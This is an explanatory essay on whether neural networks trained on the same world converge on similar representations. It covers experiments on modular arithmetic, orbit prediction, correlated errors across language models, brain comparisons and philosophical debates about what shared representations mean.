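A world model predicts how a scene will change after a given action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models become alike when they learn to predict the same environment. They used five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. Each world model had a fixed vision network, which turned images into vectors, and a predictor that learned how the vectors change. The vision networks were SigLIP, MAE, ResNet and four sizes of DINOv2, but every predictor had the same design.

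The researchers compared each predictor with one that used the smallest DINOv2. In most of the tasks, the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE became more similar to the DINOv2 one during training. This agreement usually fell at the very start of training and often rose again later, so it didn't come only from the similarity of their vision networks.

The predictor that used ResNet never became similar to the others. ResNet has an older design than the other vision networks, which are all transformers. The ResNet predictor also performed worst on most tasks, but weak performance doesn't explain the difference in the maze. There it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the predictors that used the three larger versions of DINOv2, and it was still the least similar. At least in this experiment, doing equally well at a task wasn't enough to make two networks alike.

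### Agreeing more on the problems they get wrong

If networks converge because they represent the world correctly, their representations should be most similar on the problems they can solve. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested this on 16 language models, from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

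The average CKA was 0.897 on questions that most of the models got wrong and 0.830 on questions that most of them got right. Mathematics was the exception. There the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on the hard questions and 0.89 on the easy ones. The researchers suggest that there are only a few ways to do arithmetic correctly, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They call for independent tests of this explanation because they thought of it after seeing the result.

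These CKA scores are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't calibrate them as Gröger and colleagues recommend. There were only 201 hard questions, and vectors in models like these typically have a few thousand numbers. By the formula for pure noise, vectors with 2,000 numbers would score about 0.91 on 201 questions. Real vectors aren't pure noise, so their baseline is probably lower, but a score of 0.897 still doesn't show how much the networks share. The nearest-neighbour score, which vector width affects much less, was also higher on the hard questions (0.645 versus 0.584), so the pattern may well be real even if the CKA values mean little by themselves.

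Usama and Chang also compared untrained versions of the models, with random parameters. Surprisingly, these were more similar to each other than the trained versions were, scoring 0.592 on shared neighbours compared with 0.435. Untrained networks may group questions by superficial features such as length or format, which would make their representations similar without capturing anything about the subject. Whatever the reason, a high score alone isn't evidence of learning, and researchers should compare it with the score for untrained networks of the same design.

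The models' representations were much less similar in later layers. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Inflation can't explain such a low score. Usama and Chang conclude that the models read questions in a similar way but don't reason about them in a similar way. However, the later layers also have to prepare output in each model's own vocabulary, so their representations could differ even if the models reasoned similarly.

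The largest models in this experiment were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are both from 2024 and are not frontier systems in 2026. The other studies also used models with published weights, because outside researchers can't read the internal vectors of the leading commercial systems. These findings may not apply to those systems.

### Different features from the same network

Even when two networks have similar representations, researchers still have to extract the concepts they contain, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Kirchner's proposed next step was to compare two sparse autoencoders.

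In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same network, Llama 3 8B, using the same data, and changed only the random starting point. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They found this dependence on the starting point in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. A newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, was less consistent than an older one.

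The network was the same each time, so this disagreement came from the extraction method. The problem resembles separating two voices from a pair of recordings, where several sets of sources fit the same data. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a network's representations, not as a complete list of the concepts the network uses.

Bangachev and colleagues, on the other hand, found that sparse features from different networks often agree more than the original vectors do. The two results are compatible, because Bangachev and colleagues measured whether the features group the same inputs together, not whether the features match. For example, one autoencoder might have a feature for dogs and another for snow, while a second autoencoder has separate features for dogs in snow, other dogs and other snowy scenes. Both would place two photographs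 of huskies in the snow close together, but only the first has a single feature for all dogs.

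## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Paulo and Belrose couldn't say which of their sparse autoencoders had the right features, because nobody knows which concepts Llama 3 uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They choose a rule, train a network on data that follow it, and check whether the network has learned that rule or something else that predicts just as well. They can also retrain the network from a different random starting point to see whether it reaches the same solution.

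### Clocks and pizzas

One of the simplest rules is modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such sums and worked out from the weights how the networks solved them. The networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually built a general method, and finally discarded what they had memorised. Even a single network therefore used two different solutions at different times.

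The general method is now called the clock algorithm. With 12 numbers, it places each number n on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees, then adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is once round the circle plus 60, the position of 2. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it adds angles x and y using the identities

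cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y  and  sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 8 and 6 these give (0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of 2.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks start with the same circle but average the two pairs of coordinates, which gives the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 this point is at 210 degrees, and doubling 210 gives 420 again. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, the halfway point is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210. All the halfway points for the answer 2 are on this line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

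It can do this without multiplying. If the halfway point is (u, v), a simple version of the pizza algorithm calculates

( |u| − |v| ,  (|u + v| − |u − v|) / √2 ).

For 8 and 6, the halfway point is (−0.75, −0.43), and the result is about (0.32, 0.61). That point is at an angle of about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2, at 60 degrees.

Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish between sums of opposite numbers using a single circle. The halfway point between 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, and so is the halfway point between 1 and 7, though 4 + 10 = 2 and 1 + 7 = 8. Networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, compared with 91 per cent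 with three circles.

The pizza and clock algorithms can be told apart because they predict different levels of confidence. A pizza network should be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, whereas a clock network's confidence shouldn't depend on the distance. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores from each circle, and the clock formula for only 75 per cent.

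A network's design mostly determined which algorithm it learned. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, and a transformer can do this using attention, the mechanism that adjusts how strongly each input affects the others. When the researchers weakened attention by fixing part of it at a constant value, networks switched to the pizza algorithm. Wider networks switched sooner. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

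### Which parts recur

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied how much of a network's solution reappears when the network is retrained. They used modular addition and other operations with a similar algebraic structure. The networks consistently used the same family of methods, but the particular methods varied from run to run. For addition with 113 numbers, each of a network's circles has a frequency, which is the number of times it goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 112, and different runs used different frequencies.

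This difference matters less than it seems to, because the choice of frequency is arbitrary, like the choice of Greenwich for the prime meridian. Since 113 is prime, multiplying every input and output by 2, for example, and taking the remainder after dividing by 113 changes the frequencies but leaves all the sums correct. No frequency therefore suits the task better than another.

Even the clock and the pizza may be versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, argues that both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In a pizza network trained on 59 numbers, one group of neurons responded strongly to numbers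 about four apart, so it gave a rough remainder for division by 4. The network combined several such rough remainders, and a clock network did the same.

Whether two networks have the same solution depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes one network as adding angles and the other as adding vectors. The two differ in their individual steps but may not differ at the level of remainders.

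A solution can also look messy only because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer trained to multiply numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The paper shows that the network turns multiplication into addition, much like adding hours on a clock. With 7 in place of 113, for example, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 corresponds to 3² and 6 to 3³, their product corresponds to 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier work had suggested that networks multiply in a less orderly way than they add, because the multiplication networks seemed to use every frequency at once. When researchers relabel each input with its exponent, they can see that this network uses only a few.

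### Two ways to draw a skull

Networks with identical outputs can also differ in ways that renumbering doesn't seem to remove. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. Some of the networks came from a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software bred variations of them. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to copy the finished pictures.

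Changing a single weight in the bred network that draws a skull could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured because it splits information about one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, between unconnected parts of the network. They also call it entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

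Both networks produced the same picture, so the difference came from how they reached it. Visitors to the website never had to copy a target and could keep any variation that looked promising. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large networks are fractured and entangled too, which would count against the idea that representations improve automatically with size. But their networks were tiny, and each drew only one picture. A network trained to draw thousands of faces would be more likely to represent a mouth separately.

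### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would get as far as Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

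The researchers then trained the network a little further on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. A network that already used this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

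The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems, then used software to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. For comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The software then found the correct law in all five samples.

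Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The evidence that it lacked Newton's law is stronger than the evidence that it had five other laws, because software that looks for a formula in poor predictions may fit the errors.

Another possible objection is that a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so a network could predict orbits perfectly without learning the mass, and then be unable to calculate the force. The researchers partly addressed this by including two of the true forces from each test system in the extra training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where mass affects the orbits more, and that network did no better.

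Three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given a smaller version of the force test. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and ten values of the force, but was not told that these values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training text must have included Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since 2025.

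Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own vector, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

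Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the orbits of a single planet, using ordinary coordinates instead of bins and adding noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions the network could use, then checked how accurately a linear formula could predict various quantities from its internal vectors.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
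|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions can estimate the planet's velocity but not the shape of its orbit, so it has to calculate how the force changes the motion. A network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, because noise in any one position affects a fitted ellipse less.

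The researchers got Newton's force only by withholding data, which reduced accuracy somewhat. They think the networks that fit ellipses missed the real mechanism. That seems a little harsh, since every orbit in the data was an ellipse. They also suspect that only a network using forces would work on motion unlike anything in its training data, but they didn't test this.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board matched those on the real one. The networks had learned what they needed to predict the next move. They also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, although such boards can lead to very different games.

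### The view from the Sun

Researchers have had more success when they limited what a network could store. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, gave a network simulated observations of where Mars and the Sun appear from Earth, for 3,665 weeks of Copernicus's lifetime. It had to predict where they would appear in later weeks. It could store only two numbers between input and output, and each had to change by a fixed amount every week.

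Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes slows down and moves backwards, so its apparent angle doesn't change steadily. Its angle as seen from the Sun changes steadily, by about 3.7 degrees a week on a circular orbit, and Earth's changes by about 6.9. The network stored mixtures of these two angles. According to *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019), its predictions were wrong by less than 0.4 per cent. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports that a different kind of network also found mixtures of these angles.

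The mixing is unavoidable because the sum of the two angles also changes steadily, by about 10.6 degrees a week, as does their difference, by about 3.2. A network that stores the sum and the difference has the same information as one that stores the angles themselves. The networks therefore agreed up to a linear change of coordinates. However, much of this agreement resulted from the researchers' requirement that the stored values change steadily. That requirement was a good guess about the solar system, much as Copernicus's preference for uniform circular motion was.

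In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the next frames of a video, estimated how many independent quantities the predictions required, and then trained a second network to store only that many. For a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, the correct number is four: two angles and the speeds at which they change. The method found four, and it also found the correct number, six, for a version with an elastic arm.

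When the researchers restarted the program, the number of variables stayed the same but the variables themselves changed. This is expected, because four numbers can be recombined in endless ways without losing information, and any reversible recombination still has four. Even the count isn't fully reliable. In a later comparison, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), the same method gave an average of 3.5 variables for the double pendulum, which has 4, and 4.5 for an elastic pendulum, which has 6. The paper's newer method gave 4.0 and 6.0.

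The newer method's variables also changed smoothly over time, while the older method's jumped. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that the variables were highly disorganised unless training rewarded smoothness. A person would naturally describe a swinging arm by its angle, but training the network only to predict accurately did not favour that description.

### Do two AI scientists agree?

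In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained neural networks on mechanics without specifying which form of mechanics to use. Each "scientist" was a small network that learned one function S for each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum. A final layer, shared between all the systems, predicted acceleration by combining up to 172 terms built from S and its rates of change. These terms can be combined to give either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. The scientists differed only in their random starting points.

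An AI scientist trained only on a spring used about 42 terms, although one would do, because this spring's acceleration is just −x. Fifty scientists weighted the terms very differently, but the main pattern in their final layers was strongly correlated, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the scientists agree. However, an appendix reports that for simple systems this pattern mostly corresponds to the true acceleration. Any networks that predict acceleration correctly would agree on the acceleration, so the correlation is weak evidence that they share a theory.

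The researchers also trained networks on several systems, starting with a spring, then adding a pendulum, gravity and a spring obeying special relativity. As the networks learned more systems, the number of important terms fell. In one network it went from 20 to 6 for the spring and from 10 to 5 for gravity. Some networks that had failed on an easy system succeeded on it once they also had to learn harder ones.

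Over 90 per cent of the AI scientists trained on a spring or a pendulum learned a function like the Hamiltonian, roughly the sum of kinetic and potential energy. With harder systems, most switched to something like the Lagrangian, which for simple systems is kinetic minus potential energy. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian accounted for the learned terms with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

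This doesn't settle the philosophers' argument about which version is more faithful to the world. The data consisted of positions and velocities, which suit the Lagrangian, whereas the Hamiltonian needs momentum. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this kept the Hamiltonian from doing well on the harder systems, and that the switch is therefore not very surprising. The order of training also mattered, since AI scientists that began with harder systems relied on different terms. Cushing similarly thought physicists might have settled on a different quantum theory if events had gone differently.

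Even networks restricted to the Lagrangian version may not find the textbook Lagrangian. In *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026), a network predicted an oscillator's motion well, but the function it learned didn't match the expected one. It still seems to have been a valid Lagrangian. If L is a Lagrangian for a weight on a spring, then 3L + xv, where x is the position and v the velocity, is another that implies the same motion. A researcher who compared only the formulas would wrongly report that they disagree.

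### What narrows the set of solutions

Adding different tasks seems to help more than making networks larger. Deeper networks were less likely to learn the clock or pizza algorithm. Only 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 34 per cent of those with one layer. This seems to conflict with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that larger networks are more likely to find the same best representation, though nobody has checked whether the other networks shared a different solution. In Fu and colleagues' early tests, however, larger networks agreed more.

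Making a single task harder didn't reliably help either. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to follow a marker moving along a line of two to five positions. The more positions there were, the less the networks relied on the marker's true position when they learned something new, even though they predicted legal moves perfectly.

When a network has to do many related tasks, using one method for all of them can be more efficient. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a result by Feucht and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model far larger than the networks in the addition experiments. The model uses a single mechanism for adding ordinary decimal numbers to work with months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate 12-part, 7-part and 24-part clock. So training on a wider range of tasks produced a different, more general solution than the small networks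 found, rather than just making their solution more likely.

The extra tasks must be ones that the rival solutions handle differently. With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 possible addition problems, and a good clock network and a good pizza network both solve all of them, so no addition problem could favour either. A network that fits ellipses would also fit ten million more planets on undisturbed orbits, so training on them would not favour a different method. Training on spacecraft that fire their engines halfway round could favour a different method, because their paths do not follow a single ellipse.

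## Whether agreement between learners is evidence about the world

The researchers who trained networks on clock arithmetic and simulated planets knew the right answers in advance. But nobody knows the right answers for most of what AI systems learn, and the main evidence that a system has found something real may be that other systems found it too. That evidence is weaker if the systems could all have made the same mistake.

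### Independent findings and copies

Suppose researchers look for some structure in a trained network, such as a division of animals into birds and mammals, and start from even odds that the structure is real. If it is real, they have a 0.8 chance of finding it. If it isn't, they still have a 0.2 chance of finding it, as an artefact of how the network was built or trained. By Bayes' rule, finding the structure in one network multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives a probability of 80 per cent. Finding it in a second, independent network multiplies the odds by 4 again, which makes them 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent.

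If the second network is a copy of the first, the researchers were bound to find the same thing in both, so the probability stays at 80 per cent no matter how many copies they examine.

Real networks are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is an even chance that all the networks are effectively copies of one another, and that otherwise they are independent. If the researchers find the structure in all n networks, the odds that it is real are

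(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Networks with the structure | Independent | Even chance of copies | Certainly copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82% | 80% |

If there is an even chance that the networks are copies of one another, agreement among ten is weaker evidence that a structure is real than agreement among three. Researchers miss a real structure in one network out of five, so they would find it in all ten independent networks only about 11 per cent of the time. Finding it in all ten therefore suggests that the networks are copies.

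Results from different networks are "independent" here if, once we know whether the structure is real, one network's result doesn't help us predict another's. Networks can fail this test without any copying, just as two surveyors whose tapes have the same misprint can agree on the wrong length.

### The same wrong answers

Two models may give the same right answer simply because it is right, so shared wrong answers are a better sign that the models are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

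| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models would produce the HELM figure if they shared an answer 40 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed at random. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer over 99 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

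Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. But pairs of accurate models also made more of the same mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. If this trend continues, agreement between the most capable systems will be the weakest evidence about the world.

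A more innocent explanation is that some wrong answers tempt everyone. People who don't know the capital of Australia mostly say Sydney, and they haven't all learned this from one another. Accurate models might share more mistakes because they fail only on the questions with the most tempting wrong answers.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this idea on the same two leaderboards. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model judges an answer option correctly is

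Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the option is, a is how much ability matters for it, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Most of the extra agreement disappeared once they allowed options to differ in difficulty, and some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected.

However, the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the method counted questions that those models all got wrong as hard, so the models seemed independent. Their correlation reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models also formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their accuracy, so at least some of the dependence there is real. For HELM, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were independent or just too alike for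 the method to work.

For the calculation about networks, it doesn't matter much whether the question or the training misleads the models. If every model is misled, their agreement is weak evidence either way. Correcting for difficulty would help if we knew which questions mislead all of today's learners, but nobody knows this for questions about the structure of the world.

A high correlation between forecasters' errors can also mean less than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen, and finds that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have errors with a correlation of 1, because both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

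*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It tests four language models on the features of 300 writing systems and adjusts for how common each feature is. The models still wrongly assigned the same features to scripts, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. Because the models differed more in accuracy than in their pattern of errors, the paper attributes the errors to shared training material rather than the design of any one model.

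### What the networks share

Most large language models learn from much of the same public internet, and nearly all are transformers. Companies then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, which may push them towards similar habits. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

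A vision model and a language model share much less, but people also took the photographs the vision model was trained on and chose what to photograph. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that ordinary cameras record only the wavelengths that human eyes detect, and that image compression discards detail that people rarely notice. A species that saw ultraviolet light and lived underwater would have produced very different pictures.

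Researchers also choose which systems to build. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the field often aims to imitate human reasoning and performance, and that this could make AI systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence were possible. Developers also favor designs that suit the available computer chips and do well on tests written by people. A survey of existing models would miss any strange but capable ones that nobody pursued.

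### Colours and birds

Speakers of unrelated languages have different vocabularies and often different ways of life, which makes them a useful comparison. In the World Color Survey, begun in the 1970s, researchers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. Paul Kay and Terry Regier (2003) found the centre of each colour term, then created 1,000 altered versions of the data by shifting each language's terms around the colour circle by a random amount. The real terms clustered more tightly across languages than the terms in any altered version.

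The boundaries between colour terms vary more. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour terms and doesn't separate blue from green, but it has a boundary between *nol* and *wor* that English lacks. Debi Roberson and colleagues (2000) found that English and Berinmo speakers each remembered colours better across their own language's boundary than across the other's.

The main confound is that almost everyone has the same three types of colour receptor. A bee, by contrast, has receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green, and can barely see red. So the 110 languages are far from being 110 independent findings about the world. Their agreement is good evidence about human vision, but much weaker evidence that the world itself contains a division between red and yellow.

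Names for animals are better evidence. In 1928 the biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea. He distinguished 137 species, and the local people had 136 names for them. Plant names match species less closely. When Brent Berlin and his colleagues compared the plant names of Tzeltal speakers in Mexico with botanical species, they first found that about a third of 200 names matched exactly one species. With a longer list, the figure rose to about 60 per cent, and most of the remaining names covered several species.

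Mayr and the villagers also had human eyes and brains, so they might have shared a bias. The birds provide a separate check, because they mostly mate with their own species, which they recognise by song, plumage and behaviour. If a bird, a hunter and a museum zoologist all divide the species in the same way, the division probably isn't a quirk of human psychology. It also helps that Mayr worked in one area, where neighbouring species tend to be clearly distinct.

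Agreement is weaker for broader groups of animals. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer (1967) reported that the Kalam people of New Guinea grouped bats with most birds but put the cassowary, a large flightless bird, in its own category. People who agree about kinds may also draw different conclusions from them. In a 1997 study, Alejandro López and colleagues asked American students and Itza' Maya people in Guatemala to sort their local mammals, and both groups sorted them in ways that resembled the scientific classification. The researchers then asked which animals, if they caught a disease, would suggest that all mammals could catch it. The students preferred a varied set of animals, while the Itza' tended to reason about where animals live and how the disease might spread.

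### Brains and networks

Brain scans allow a more direct comparison. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, they trained a program to turn brain activity into a vector that stayed similar when the person saw the same picture again. They used different pictures for each person.

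They then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's vectors with another's, without knowing which vectors corresponded. The vec2vec system does much the same for networks. They tested the rotation on 515 pictures that everyone had seen but that were not used in training. After rotation, one person's vector for a picture was closest to the other person's vector for the same picture 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. The match rate rose to 82 per cent when the researchers made all eight people's rotations consistent with one another.

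This is strong evidence that people's visual systems arrange pictures in similar ways. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues note a remaining confound: they used the same program design and training objective for everyone. This may have made the arrangements look more alike, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a program that ignored the pictures couldn't pick the right one out of 515. The eight people also share a species, and all the photographs came from one collection.

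The match between people and artificial networks was much weaker, even though the researchers used paired examples to fit the mapping between them. A flexible linear mapping identified the right picture 51 per cent of the time for the best of four networks. A rotation-like mapping, which keeps the network's own geometry, reached at most 29 per cent. So some of what people's brains have in common may come from being human. The comparison isn't quite fair to the networks, though, because the researchers used only each network's final layer.

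Agreement between humans and monkeys is an intermediate case. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues, who compared brain recordings from humans and macaques viewing the same 92 pictures. The two species' brains arranged the pictures in partly similar ways. But humans and macaques share an ancestor that lived about 25 to 30 million years ago, and probably inherited much of their visual system from it.

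Many more researchers have compared brains with language models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies from 2023 to 2025. In 22 of them, researchers gave people and models the same material, fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from the model's vectors, and measured how well it predicted new activity. If models and brains are both converging on reality, better models should predict brain activity more accurately.

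Several of the studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better, but larger models also have longer vectors, which give the formula more numbers to use. One group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After they allowed for vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another group found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

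López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence with scale, although they accept that scale isn't the whole explanation. Their conclusion seems generous, because the two results above suggest the benefit either levels off early or comes from vector length. And since people wrote the text the models learned from, a match with human brains might show only that the models had learned how people think.

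### What a shared state represents

Even if the learners were completely independent, their agreement wouldn't settle what they agree about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to neural networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a network has an internal state that becomes active when the network receives a picture of a dog, or of a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and be wrong when the picture shows a horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be correct. It is active on exactly the same occasions either way. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't help, because both readings fit that network too.

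Landau and Keren connect this with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks can look more similar by chance, but the two problems are separate. Even if two networks matched far better than chance, it could still be unclear whether their shared state was about dogs.

A realist can reply that what a state represents depends on its function. A smoke alarm goes off for both fires and burnt toast, but its function is to detect fires, so going off for burnt toast is a false alarm. On older versions of this theory, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, an animal's internal states get their functions from evolution. That would leave out AI systems, along with Donald Davidson's imaginary Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to come from learning as well. On this version, Swampman's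 states would mean nothing definite at first, but would come to represent things as he acted and learned from the results.

Shea's account works well for a network trained to label animals, since training corrects it whenever it labels a horse as a dog. It is harder to apply to a network that only predicts text. Training corrects that network for predicting the wrong words, so its state might represent dogs or merely the contexts in which people write "dog". Landau and Keren recommend tracing how later parts of a network use a state. This could rule out some interpretations of what the state represents, but the clearest cases would be systems that act in the world, because their success depends on actual dogs.

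A structural realist might say that the network's individual states don't need definite meanings, as long as the pattern of similarities among them matches a pattern in the world. Unless the realist restricts which patterns count, this reply faces Newman's objection that almost any collection of things has almost any structure.

### Human practice

*Reality and Practice*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that networks are converging but gives a different account of what they converge on. In Huh and colleagues' proof, the networks end up with the same table of how often things occur together. The paper argues that the proof does not require an ideal reality behind that table. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that board games, ball games and card games share overlapping resemblances but no single common feature. In this view,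 categories are useful ways to compress experience, and vision and language models agree because people use words and pictures together, within limits set by the physical world.

If the agreement between networks reflects people's habits, what they converge on should change as those habits change. A network trained on text from 1930 would place "computer" close to "clerk", because a computer was then a person who did calculations, while one trained on text from 2026 would place it close to "keyboard".

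The best realist reply is that some concepts depend much less on habits than others. The paper itself allows that the physical world limits what people can do, and a practice that treated ice as hotter than steam wouldn't last. The two sides should therefore expect different results from separate models trained on text from different centuries, or from cultures with little contact. A realist would expect concepts like "ice", "steam" and "winter" to keep nearly the same arrangement while "computer" moved. This result wouldn't be conclusive, because everyone who wrote the text needed to keep warm, and that shared need could also explain the agreement.

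### Dragons

Ramidi and Scharp also accept that networks share a common structure, and they distinguish this from four further claims: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents reality at the most fundamental level. They reject only the last claim and take no position on the other three.

One of their arguments is about dragons. In the networks' representations, the word for "dragon" is near the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are near pictures of serpents and monsters. So networks agree about dragons much as they agree about dogs. If their agreement about dogs is evidence that dogs exist, their agreement about dragons would seem to be the same kind of evidence that dragons exist.

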